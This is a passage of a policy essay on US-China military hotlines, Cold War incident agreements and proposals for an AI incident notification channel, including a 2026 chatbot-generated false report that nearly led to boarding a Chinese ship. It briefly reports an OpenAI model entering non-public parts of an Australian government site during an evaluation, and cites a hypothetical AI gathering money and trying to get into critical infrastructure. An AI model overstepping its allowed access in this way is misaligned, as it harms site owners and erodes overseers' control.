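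Johnson could have given a false explanation just as easily, but the Soviet Union could soon check his account by watching where the aircraft went. Kosygin also had little reason to think Johnson was lying, because neither government wanted to be drawn into the war.

### The lines to Beijing

The first US-China line grew out of talks that began after the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996. In April 1998, the two countries' foreign ministers announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. The Defense Telephone Link between their defence authorities followed in 2008, after years of American requests, and they added video to it in 2015. The two countries set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016.

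To use the defence link, one government asks the other for a call or video conference, and senior officials then speak over encrypted lines. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, the agreement gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond, although it doesn't stop officials from talking at once. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describe the 48 hours as notice the caller must give. On either reading, a government can leave a request unanswered for two days without breaking the rules.

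Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, described how China handles hotline messages in an interview with Mishra (2024), in *China*. A telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, reportedly receives messages from foreign defence ministries and decides which military body should get them. An American message therefore reaches the central party bureaucracy before any officer who might know about the incident. A separate space hotline lets American operators warn their Chinese counterparts of an imminent satellite collision without going through diplomats.

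David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 arrangement for the Pentagon, says Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he says, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready to talk, and then "nothing would happen."

The table below follows Freeman and McFarland, except for the 2009 case, which comes from Fortune.

| Crisis | American attempt | Result |
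|---|---|---|
| 1999: US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001: a US reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry in Beijing | No answer for 12 hours |
| 2009: Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | US officials telephone their Chinese counterparts | The phone rings unanswered, and officials talk about 24 hours later |
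| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | The US Navy radios the ship | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them; apparently nobody uses the defence link |
| 2020: China fears a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley uses the defence link | His Chinese counterpart talks to him |
| 2022: Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley try to contact their counterparts | They cannot reach them |
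| 2023: the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin requests a call on the defence link | China's defence minister refuses |

Only the 2020 and 2023 cases clearly involved the Defense Telephone Link, which did not exist in 1999 or 2001. Karson and Koh write that a call on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 2001, but Freeman and McFarland describe an ambassador telephoning a ministry in the city where he worked. The 2022 case is also unclear, because neither account specifies which line Austin and Milley tried, and China did not formally suspend the Defense Telephone Link when it suspended other military talks.

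A list like this probably makes the lines look worse than they are. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, argues that incidents the two militaries settle quietly never reach the headlines. He was on the National Security Council staff in 2009 and recalls that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the standoff over the surveillance ship. The phone went unanswered at first, but the two sides talked a day later. That delay was acceptable in a standoff between ships but would be far too long for a false missile warning.

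### Beijing's reasons and the American reply

Many Chinese officials and scholars see a hotline as a way for the United States to provoke a crisis and then talk its way out of the consequences. In 2021, a defence ministry spokesperson, Tan Kefei, said Washington should not claim to want a hotline while "boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific". Zhang Tuosheng (2025), in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management*, objects to an American habit of "first creating a crisis or risk and then demanding crisis management", and cites Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Freeman and McFarland compare the Chinese view to the idea that seatbelts encourage speeding. On this view, American pilots may fly closer to the Chinese coast if they know a telephone call can settle a collision.

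China used this reasoning in 2023. Its defence ministry said it had refused Austin's call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, and complained that shooting down the balloon had violated international norms. Taking the call might have made the shootdown look like a routine matter for officials to settle.

Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, told the Senate that the difficulty of reaching Chinese officers was "really dangerous". He accused China of opening and closing vital channels to show whether it was pleased with Washington. The American case is that governments need a crisis line most when relations are bad, and that even a government with a fair grievance would not want an accidental war. The hotlines cannot be the main reason for American reconnaissance flights near China, which began decades before either line existed. But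 the seatbelt argument may still be partly right, because the hotlines might make the flights seem safer than they are.

China's chain of command delays answers even when nobody wants to punish Washington. Freeman and McFarland explain that information and orders mostly flow downwards, and that junior officials who spoke to a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. Officials don't want to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. The Americans can also ask for the wrong person. In 2021, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces. Chinese media complained that protocol required him to approach China's defence minister instead.

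Beijing may also find the uncertainty useful. Haenle reports that some in China consider military contact counterproductive because it reduces uncertainty when the Chinese military is trying to deter American forces in the region. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing puts building up its ability to retaliate, and keeping it secret, ahead of reassurance. If Chinese planners thought doubts about their AI made American commanders more cautious, they would have a reason not to answer questions about it.

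China did take a call in 2020, when it feared that President Trump might start a conflict with it before the election. Milley assured his counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland think China welcomed the call because it believed American military action might be imminent. In 2023, when China did not answer, the United States wanted to explain itself and China did not feel under threat. Two calls are little evidence, but they suggest that Beijing would be more likely to answer if it feared that American software was about to start a war than if Washington was worried about Chinese software.

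Chinese experts see some use for hotlines. Zhang Tuosheng wants the two governments to use them before and during crises, with less advance notice required for each call. Zhang Gaosheng (2025), in *Safety Valve Needed for Crisis Management*, proposes round-the-clock lines at several levels of command. Both insist that preventing crises should come first, by which they largely mean that the United States should change its conduct over Taiwan and in the South China Sea.

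### The military memorandum of 2026

After years of interruptions, the US and Chinese militaries began talking more in 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told guests at the Chinese embassy in Washington that his department was "actively repairing a once broken military-to-military channel", as Robson (2026) reports in Stars and Stripes. In September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The one-page Chinese readout gave few details, ABC News notes.

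Officials from both militaries then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), a Pentagon principal director and a Chinese senior colonel led the talks and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. China's defence ministry said the two sides discussed how to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation", as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). Neither account mentions a signing.

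The two sides were trying to finish the memorandum before the Shenzhen summit, but disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, according to unnamed sources in a South China Morning Post report that Tserkovny (2026) relays in Russian in *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents*. By early December, after the summit, there was still no public sign that the memorandum had been signed. The two militaries still held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

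If American officials are causing the delay, Chinese reluctance is not the only obstacle to better lines. But a signed agreement would not guarantee that Beijing answers. Freeman and McFarland show that China has often negotiated such agreements to repair relations after a period of tension, then left the lines unused in the next crisis. The memorandum would be more reassuring if it shortened the 48-hour period or let a duty officer confirm that a message had arrived without first asking the leadership.

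### Which decisions a call can still reach

Even a government that is willing to answer needs time. If each side takes five minutes to write a message, five to translate one, and ten to find and brief someone who can decide, a question and its answer take 40 minutes. That is longer than the 15–30 minutes that Chinese military researchers give for an American nuclear decision today, and far longer than the 90 seconds they fear AI will allow. Two automated systems that reacted to each other every 30 seconds could exchange 80 moves in that time, and 1,440 in the 12 hours that the American ambassador waited in 2001.

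Only part of the escalation between A and B would run at that speed. A's software can score B's flights within seconds, but B's commanders need longer to notice the resulting alert and decide what it means. The times in this table are rough guesses, except for the nuclear launch range.

| Decision | Time available | Could a call help? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile | Seconds | No |
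| A's leaders launch on a warning of attack | 90 seconds to 30 minutes | Only if the two sides are already talking |
| A puts its missile crews on alert | Minutes to an hour | If B answers at once |
| B disperses its bombers after seeing the alert | Hours | Yes |
| A or B retaliates for an accident | Hours to days | Yes |
| A switches its software from automatic alerts to human approval | Minutes to days | Yes |

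A hotline can therefore interrupt this chain of events at the points where people are still making the decisions. It helps most if B sends a message before the flights take off, when nobody is in a hurry. It helps least if A has delegated the alert to software and B has delegated the response, because then no person on either side is waiting for an answer.

A and B could also agree in advance that opening the line requires both to return certain decisions to people for an hour. This would allow time for a slow conversation. But B could not check that A had done so, and a government planning an attack could open the line to slow its rival down.

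AI also makes the call itself harder. In 1967, Johnson knew why the aircraft were flying. An officer whose software has just ordered a strange alert may need hours to find out why. Karson and Koh point out that existing hotlines lack people with the expertise to describe an AI incident and judge how serious it is. The two governments also have no shared definitions or procedures for such incidents. An honest first message from A might have to be that it did not order the alert on purpose and does not yet know what happened.

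A text link would suit this kind of message. Christian Ruhl, a global risks specialist cited by Freeman and McFarland, proposes a text-based US-China hotline that would let the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A Chinese duty officer could then confirm that a warning had arrived without committing the government to anything, which might avoid breaking the rule that nobody speaks before the leaders decide. The Americans would at least know that they didn't need to find another way to send the warning.

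Machine translation could save several of the 40 minutes, but someone would still have to check it. If the software translated the Chinese word *anquan* as "security" when the writer meant "safety", a report of an accident could be misread as a report of an attack.

### Forged voices and messages

Impostors can cause a crisis without AI. In November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert before learning the call was a hoax. AI has made such impersonation easier. In 2025, somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to at least three foreign ministers.

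The Mumbai caller used an ordinary telephone line, and the 2025 impostor used a commercial messaging app. An impostor would also have to steal the keys or get into one of the terminals to forge a message on an encrypted hotline. Convincing fake voices therefore make a dedicated line more valuable, because officials can no longer rely on recognising someone they have met. They also make improvised channels riskier. Austin might have tried a personal telephone or an intermediary when he could not get through in 2022 and 2023, but a Chinese general would now have good reason to doubt any such call.

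Encryption can confirm which terminal sent a message, but not who was using it. If B received a message that A's president had ordered all forces to stand down, B would want to know that it came from the president and not from a rebellious officer or a hacker inside A's command post. B could ask for confirmation over a second, independent line, or ask a question that only the president's staff could answer. Each check takes time, so the two governments would benefit from rehearsing them during test calls.

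Fakes also give governments an excuse to ignore genuine warnings. A leader could claim to have mistaken a warning for a forgery, and the sender would struggle to prove otherwise without a signature that both sides had agreed to accept.

### Sturdier links for several countries

War may cut a hotline just when governments need it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has an initiative called CATALINK that promotes a secure and resilient communication system that all nuclear-armed states could share. In October 2023, the institute set up a working group of experts to develop the idea. Ruhl argues for text because it needs less equipment than voice or video and is easier to protect from damage.

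A shared system would also connect the many pairs of nuclear-armed states that have no hotline. Linking all nine states pair by pair would take 36 separate lines. If one government's early-warning software malfunctioned, it could use the shared system to send the other eight the same message at once. If it had to call them one at a time, some might react before they heard from it.

But some messages are unsuitable for a group. A might admit to B that its radar was out of order but would not want seven other governments to know. Mishra, who works on CATALINK, acknowledges that the biggest obstacle has been a lack of political will. Zhao told her that China prefers private, bilateral channels for substantive messages and uses multilateral meetings for publicity. He thinks Beijing might accept a multilateral channel among friendly countries, such as the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation,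 but would rather deal with rivals one at a time. He adds that widely supported international norms often influence Chinese policy, so a system that many other countries had already joined might be harder for China to refuse.

Better equipment would not have changed the US-China record much. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, another think tank, says the two governments disagree about what a military hotline is for, and that the trouble has never been technical. Zhao mentions a proposed line between China's Southern Theater Command and the US Indo-Pacific Command that would address the delays more directly. Officers following the same ships and aircraft could then talk without going through Zhongnanhai, but only if China's leaders had authorised them in advance.

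A shared network would also be hard to extend to Taiwan, where a US-China war is most likely to start. Beijing and Taipei opened a high-level hotline in 2015, but Beijing suspended it the next year, after Taiwan elected a president who was less keen on unification. Beijing regards Taiwan as an internal matter and is wary of outside go-betweens there, so it would probably refuse to let Taipei join a network of states.

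## Notifying a rival of an AI incident

Incident notification requires less of both governments than a hotline call, which can fail because one of the leaders is not ready to talk. One duty desk sends another a warning in an agreed format. The sender reports what has happened without arguing about blame or asking for anything, and the receiving desk only has to confirm receipt and pass the message on.

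Suppose A's warning software has just put missile crews on alert without an order. A's duty officer might write: "Software raised the alert level of two missile units at 14:10. Officers cancelled the alert at 14:22. No missile has left its base. The cause is unknown. We will send another message by 16:00." B can compare some of this with its satellite images, and it now has an explanation for the alert other than a coming attack. If A's government decided in advance to send a message after every such event, the president does not have to approve this one. That could suit Beijing, where officials hesitate to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response.

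The warning also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier that it would launch a scientific rocket, but nobody had passed this on to the crews. They reported a possible missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase before the Russians worked out that the rocket was heading away from them.

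### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement in September 1971. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also promised to give notice before launching any missile that would leave its own territory in the other's direction. The hotline would carry the urgent messages.

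The agreement also covered warning systems. A state had to notify its rival if its sensors detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applied even if the state did not yet know whether the sensors were right. A is in much the same position when its software scores B's flights as preparation for an attack.

Launch notices became routine, but the two governments were less forthcoming about false alarms. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into American warning computers, which then showed a large Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain after the story reached the press. Moscow kept the false alarm that Petrov caught in 1983 secret until after the Cold War. In both cases, a government could reason that its officers had caught the error in time, so there had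 been no risk of war and nothing to report. An AI agreement that applied only to incidents "creating a risk of war" would let governments stay silent for the same reason.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with more common incidents, in which American and Soviet ships shadowed each other closely, aimed their guns at each other and occasionally collided. It required ships to keep clear of each other and signal what they were about to do, and it banned simulated attacks. The navies normally had to give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident they exchanged information through their naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review the incidents.

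Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the meetings continued through several bad periods in US-Soviet relations. It probably helped that naval officers ran the meetings, mostly out of public view, and that both navies wanted to avoid losing sailors. The agreement did not prevent a deliberate clash in February 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

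It also relied on the judgement of captains. A captain told to stay "well clear" of another ship can allow for fog, traffic and how nervous the other captain may be. Before an unmanned ship can follow that instruction, somebody has to turn it into specific distances and conditions, and the other navy will not know which ones they chose.

### Risk reduction centres and maritime talks

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following year. Staff in each capital work around the clock and send notices in fixed formats over a dedicated link. According to Karson and Koh, the American center's director is a State Department official and its deputy is a senior active-duty officer, traditionally from the Air Force.

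Most of the traffic has been routine. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices, many of them about moving a missile or bomber from one place to another. From handling these notices, the staff know that the link works and what an ordinary message looks like. Russia stopped sending New START notices after it suspended the treaty in 2023, but said it would still announce test launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

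In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for cyber incidents as well. This agreement is probably the closest precedent for AI. In October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. That warning was a very political accusation, so a link built for technical notices can also carry protests.

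China and the United States have no such centres. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), signed in January 1998, provides for regular talks between officers about safety at sea and in the air. It sets no rules of conduct for ships and does not oblige either side to report a collision. In 2014, the two defence ministries added non-binding memoranda on encounters and on notice of major military activities.

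When an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, diplomats handled the crisis, and the two militaries held a special meeting under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) about five months later. China cancelled the MMCA talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024. The MMCA has thus been more useful for reviewing incidents than for dealing with them as they happen.

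### Designs for AI incidents

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. It would set rules for autonomous military systems similar to those in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also suggested that countries mark systems to show how autonomous they are and keep autonomous systems out of certain areas.

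A state would gain by disclosing some of the rules its machines follow. If B's crews know that A's drones fire only when fired upon, they know to avoid firing first. A would be much less willing to disclose how close a boat can come before its software classifies the boat as a threat, since B could then send boats to just outside that distance. An agreement to disclose such rules could prevent some incidents, but the two governments would still need a way to report the rest.

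In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, written for the legal and security site Lawfare, Ruhl (2024) starts from the 1971 agreement instead. He proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", under which the two countries would report AI accidents over a new line or their existing ones. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that an AI system from a third country is gathering money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The same arrangement would cover both military and civilian cases.

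Ruhl would also consider advance notice of large AI training runs and new military AI systems, similar to the notice of missile launches agreed in 1971. This would be harder to accept than missile notice. A rival will see a long-range missile test anyway, so announcing it gives little away. But the rival may not see a training run or a software update in a command post, and an announcement would reveal where to look. Ruhl points out that a 2023 executive order already required American companies to notify their own government of such runs. Trump revoked that order in 2025, however, and notifying a rival is a much bigger step than notifying one's own regulator.

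The Cold War models have drawn some Chinese interest. Ruhl cites Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, who has pointed to the 1972 agreement as a success the two countries could learn from.

The most detailed plans come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Karson and Koh, writing after the Beijing summit of May 2026, propose a small, voluntary channel between the United States and China that creates no enforceable commitments. It would carry technical facts about an incident, but not intelligence, arguments about AI governance or claims about who was responsible. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator can demand.

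The proposed channel would deal with dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft of models by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Governments would use other channels for incidents they attribute to the other state. A three-tier framework would set when the two sides use the channel and how it operates in each case. It draws on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. For example, a government might share a newly discovered weakness in a type of model at a routine exchange, report that somebody had exploited it, and then work with the other government to stop the damage. Regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep the staff in practice, much as missile notices did for the risk reduction centres.

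Karson and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies because they expect military institutions to be more exposed to political disputes. In the United States, the State Department could lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already has testing agreements with the main AI companies. They suggest an AI version of the risk reduction center, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. China could pair its foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, its main AI regulator, or let the regulator lead so that messages reach technical staff sooner.

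Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose something larger for the same institute. Karson Elmgren worked on both plans. Their standing dialogue would have four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- setting up procedures for notification;
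- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

One proposal is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, industry representatives, and military and civilian cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels, including the MMCA and the Defense Telephone Link, would cover military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

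The definitions and reviews may matter more than the notices. B learns little from a message that "an autonomous system behaved unexpectedly" unless both governments mean the same thing by "autonomous". A's first report is also likely to be incomplete, but a review some months later, when nobody is deciding whether to fire back, could establish what went wrong.

The civilian hosts are poorly suited to handling military AI incidents. Regulators who test companies' models would not know why A's missile warning software ordered an alert, and may not have clearance to ask. Godek and Elmgren therefore send military cases to the defence channels, but those channels have a poor record. A possible compromise, based on the risk reduction centres, is to have a civilian run the desk with a military officer as deputy, who has the authority to get an answer from a command post.

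Karson and Koh think the politics have become easier. Americans have worried that China would demand concessions for taking part, but China has less reason to do so if it also fears AI accidents. They note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and that Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". They also think Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model made the Trump administration take such risks more seriously. But these fears mostly concern civilian models, and agreement about those may not extend to warning systems and weapons.

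### The terms of the 2026 channel

In September 2026, each government published a single sentence on the AI incident channel, saying they had agreed to establish it. In his New York speech on 10 November, Bessent described it as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted either government to be able to notify the other quickly about an incident involving its own models.

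The scope is vague. In the United States, "its models" must include those that companies own, because companies build nearly all of the most advanced ones. The government would then depend on a company to tell it about an incident first. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government site for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The company held the facts about that incident, and neither Washington nor Beijing could have sent a useful notice without them. Karson and Koh concede that domestic reporting of AI incidents is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that waiting for it to mature would take too long.

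Both governments' sentences also leave open whether military systems are included. The two militaries are negotiating their own memorandum on crisis communication, so each side could assume that a fault in a missile warning system falls under that memorandum instead.

As of 17 November, EconoTimes had found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz noted in September that the threshold for reporting and the kinds of notice were unclear. The governments may have settled some of these points privately. If they have not, one side could expect a message about an event that the other considers trivial, and interpret the other's silence as concealment.

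Karson and Koh's definition of an AI incident could serve as a threshold for notification. They define it as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The table compares this definition with a rule modelled on the 1971 duty to report puzzling signals from warning systems. The table's answers are judgements, since neither text was written for these cases.

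| Event | Karson and Koh's definition | A rule modelled on the 1971 duty |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal an advanced model and attack power grids in several countries | Yes | No |
| An OpenAI model enters closed parts of an Australian statistics site | Probably not | No |
| A's software puts missile crews on alert, and officers cancel it | Doubtful | Yes, if A admits that it could have led to war |
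| A chatbot wrongly places nuclear components on a Chinese ship | Doubtful | Only if the rule covers intelligence software as well as radars |

The definition suits disasters that spread better than it suits military misreadings. If someone catches a misreading, it may need only a short explanation to the other government, not a large-scale response. A channel meant to prevent inadvertent escalation would therefore need a second trigger, such as any AI error that has changed the alert level or movements of forces the rival can see.

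In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, a government could still mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the two countries could start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust may get in the way.

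### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly concluded that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. The false intelligence report, which Lillis and Cohen revealed on 18 September, is a useful test because an AI error nearly caused an encounter between American and Chinese forces. The analyst had given the chatbot intelligence from the Pacific branch of US Special Operations Command in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

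*AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026) states that two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying and did not say where it was going. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

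The remark about war is one person's opinion. If the Americans had boarded and found nothing, the episode might have ended with a Chinese protest and an American apology. It might also have ended with casualties, since the boarding party would have expected a nuclear cargo and the crew would not have known why armed men were coming aboard.

No channel to Beijing could have helped at first, because nobody in the American military knew that anything was wrong. The analyst had used AI to write up the error as a standard report, which made it harder to spot. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence, and that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI output. A note on the first page saying that a chatbot had identified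 the cargo would have helped more at this point than a channel to Beijing.

Once the military was planning to board, American officials could have asked China what the ship was carrying. But if they believed the report, they had a reason not to ask, because asking would have given the crew time to throw the cargo overboard. They would also have expected Beijing to deny the charge whether or not it was true.

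In a similar case without AI in 1993, American intelligence held that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it at the highest level, but Washington did not believe the denial. US forces followed the ship for weeks until it docked in Saudi Arabia, where an inspection with Saudi and American participation found none of the chemicals. Asking China had not settled the question, but the delay left time for the inspection, and nobody boarded the ship by force.

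In 2026, if the ship's crew had reported the approaching aircraft, Beijing could have asked what was happening while they were still on their way. A diplomat in Washington might simply have repeated the accusation. A technical desk that dealt with AI incidents every week would have been more likely to ask whether AI had produced the report, which was the question that mattered. Officials did look more closely at the intelligence without prompting from China, but only shortly before the operation.

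After the Americans called off the boarding, they knew what had gone wrong and could have sent an accurate notice. The press accounts do not mention any message to Beijing. An explanation would have been worth sending if the crew or a Chinese satellite had noticed the aircraft. Otherwise, it would have told China about an incident it did not know about and revealed that Washington had intercepted communications related to the ship. Beijing could read about the incident in September anyway, though the account came from anonymous sources rather than the Pentagon.

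Notifying China would have been most valuable if the United States had boarded the ship. Within an hour of finding ordinary cargo, the United States could have told China that it had acted on a faulty report, that it was releasing the ship, and whether anyone was hurt. Chinese commanders would then have had less reason to expect further attacks on their shipping, though the notice would not have excused the boarding.

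Bessent pressed for the incident channel at meetings with Chinese officials the weekend after CNN published its report, and some commentators infer a connection from the timing. The timing is weak evidence because others had already proposed such a channel, Ruhl two years earlier and Karson and Koh after the May summit.

### An incident that may be an attack

Karson and Koh would exclude hostile acts by either state from their channel. This is sensible for a small technical office, but the sender often cannot tell at first whether an incident was a hostile act. If A's warning software shows aircraft that are not there, the cause might be a bug, a criminal, or B's hackers.

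If B was responsible, a full notice would help B by confirming that its intrusion had worked, which an attacker often doesn't know. If B was not responsible and A stayed silent, B might see A's forces go on alert and not know why. A could deal with both possibilities by explaining only the activity B can already see. A might say that some units had changed their alert status because of an unverified reading, that it was checking the reading and that it had not decided to attack. It would leave out which software had failed and how.

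The two governments could also agree that sending a notice does not imply an opinion about the cause. They would then report every unexplained event through the technical channel first, and move to the political or military one if either government decided to blame the other. Without this rule, officials might hold back a warning for days while intelligence agencies argued about who was responsible.

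The response to an incident can cause the next one. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* warns that states may respond to an AI-powered military crisis with AI-enabled platforms, which could also fail. If A sends drones to search for the source of the phantom aircraft, and one of them strays towards B's coast, B needs a second notice. This is a reason to say in every notice when the next message will come, even if there may be nothing new to report.

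### Admitting a fault

The general problem with disclosure is sharper when a government reports a fault in its own system, because the report also tells its rival about a weakness. If state A announces that its radar software cannot tell storms from bombers, state B's planners will learn that a storm could hide an attack.

Whether A gains by sending a notice depends largely on what B has seen. Suppose that B has noticed the strange alert, that there is a 2% chance of B treating it as preparation for an attack, and that this would cost A 200 times as much as revealing the fault. The expected cost of silence is then 0.02 × 200, or four times the cost of the notice, assuming that the notice removes the danger completely. But if there is only one chance in ten that B noticed the alert, the expected cost of silence falls to 0.4 times the cost of the notice, and A does better to say nothing. (The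 numbers are invented.)

This helps to explain why governments announced missile launches reliably but kept false alarms to themselves. Rivals can see a launch, but a false alarm that officers catch internally stays hidden unless someone talks to the press. A realistic agreement would therefore focus on incidents with visible effects. It would let the sender report the effect at once, wait until its engineers had fixed the fault to report the cause, and keep some causes secret permanently.

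The drawback is that B would not learn about near misses, which are the best evidence of how reliable A's software is. The two governments might include these, without dates or system names, in the routine information sharing that Godek and Elmgren propose. For example, A could say that its operators had twice accepted a machine's recommendation without looking at the evidence, a problem B may well share, and explain how it had responded.

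### The malfunction excuse

A government could also use a channel for reporting malfunctions to pass off deliberate acts as accidents. It could send a drone to ram a rival's patrol boat, report a software fault within minutes and express regret. If the rival accepts the explanation every time, the government can keep using drones to harass it at little risk, but if the rival never accepts it, a genuine fault could start a fight.

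Rivals disbelieved claims of error long before AI. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States said its planners had used outdated maps and targeted the wrong building. It compensated the victims and paid for the damage, but many people in China, including officials, still thought the attack was deliberate.

In March 2022, an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed. India took two days to acknowledge the incident publicly and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, but did not retaliate. In August, India's air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures. India's first explanation was therefore incomplete at best, though there is no evidence that anyone launched the missile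 on purpose. The two countries already had agreements on nuclear accidents and ballistic missile tests, but neither covered a conventional cruise missile.

Military AI makes the excuse more plausible, because such software is known to behave unexpectedly sometimes. It also makes the excuse harder to disprove, because A controls the logs that contain the evidence. A might still hesitate to use it, because in surveys experts have been less forgiving of machines than of people, and blaming the software could bring a harsher response than blaming a junior officer.

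B can check A's claim against what A does next. If A believes its drones have a dangerous fault, it should ground all drones of that type until it finds the cause. An honest government would want to suspend those patrols for a few weeks anyway for safety, while one that faked the fault would lose the use of drones it wanted to keep flying. If the same kind of drone is back beside B's boats the next morning, B has good reason to doubt the explanation.

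A pattern of incidents over time is more informative than any single case. Suppose A sends a quarter of its drone patrols to a disputed reef. If faults struck at random, the chance that five in a row would happen at the reef is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. B would have to allow for innocent reasons why faults might be more common there, such as heavier traffic or jamming by B's own forces. It would also need to know how often A's drones fail where nobody is watching, which is a good reason for the two countries to exchange routine reports of harmless faults. A could invent some such reports to disguise the pattern, but that would make its drones look unreliable to every country it hopes to deter.

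A could also make its logs harder to falsify. Every day, it could send B a digital fingerprint of each hour's drone records, a short code that changes if anybody alters the records. The codes would reveal nothing about the records' contents. After a collision, A could release the record for that hour, and B could check that it matched the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the record after A sent the code. It would not show that the record was true when the drone made it, or that no officer had given the order by radio. The codes would take almost no effort to send, and they would give staff on both sides a routine task on days without an incident.

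## Unofficial dialogues and multilateral meetings

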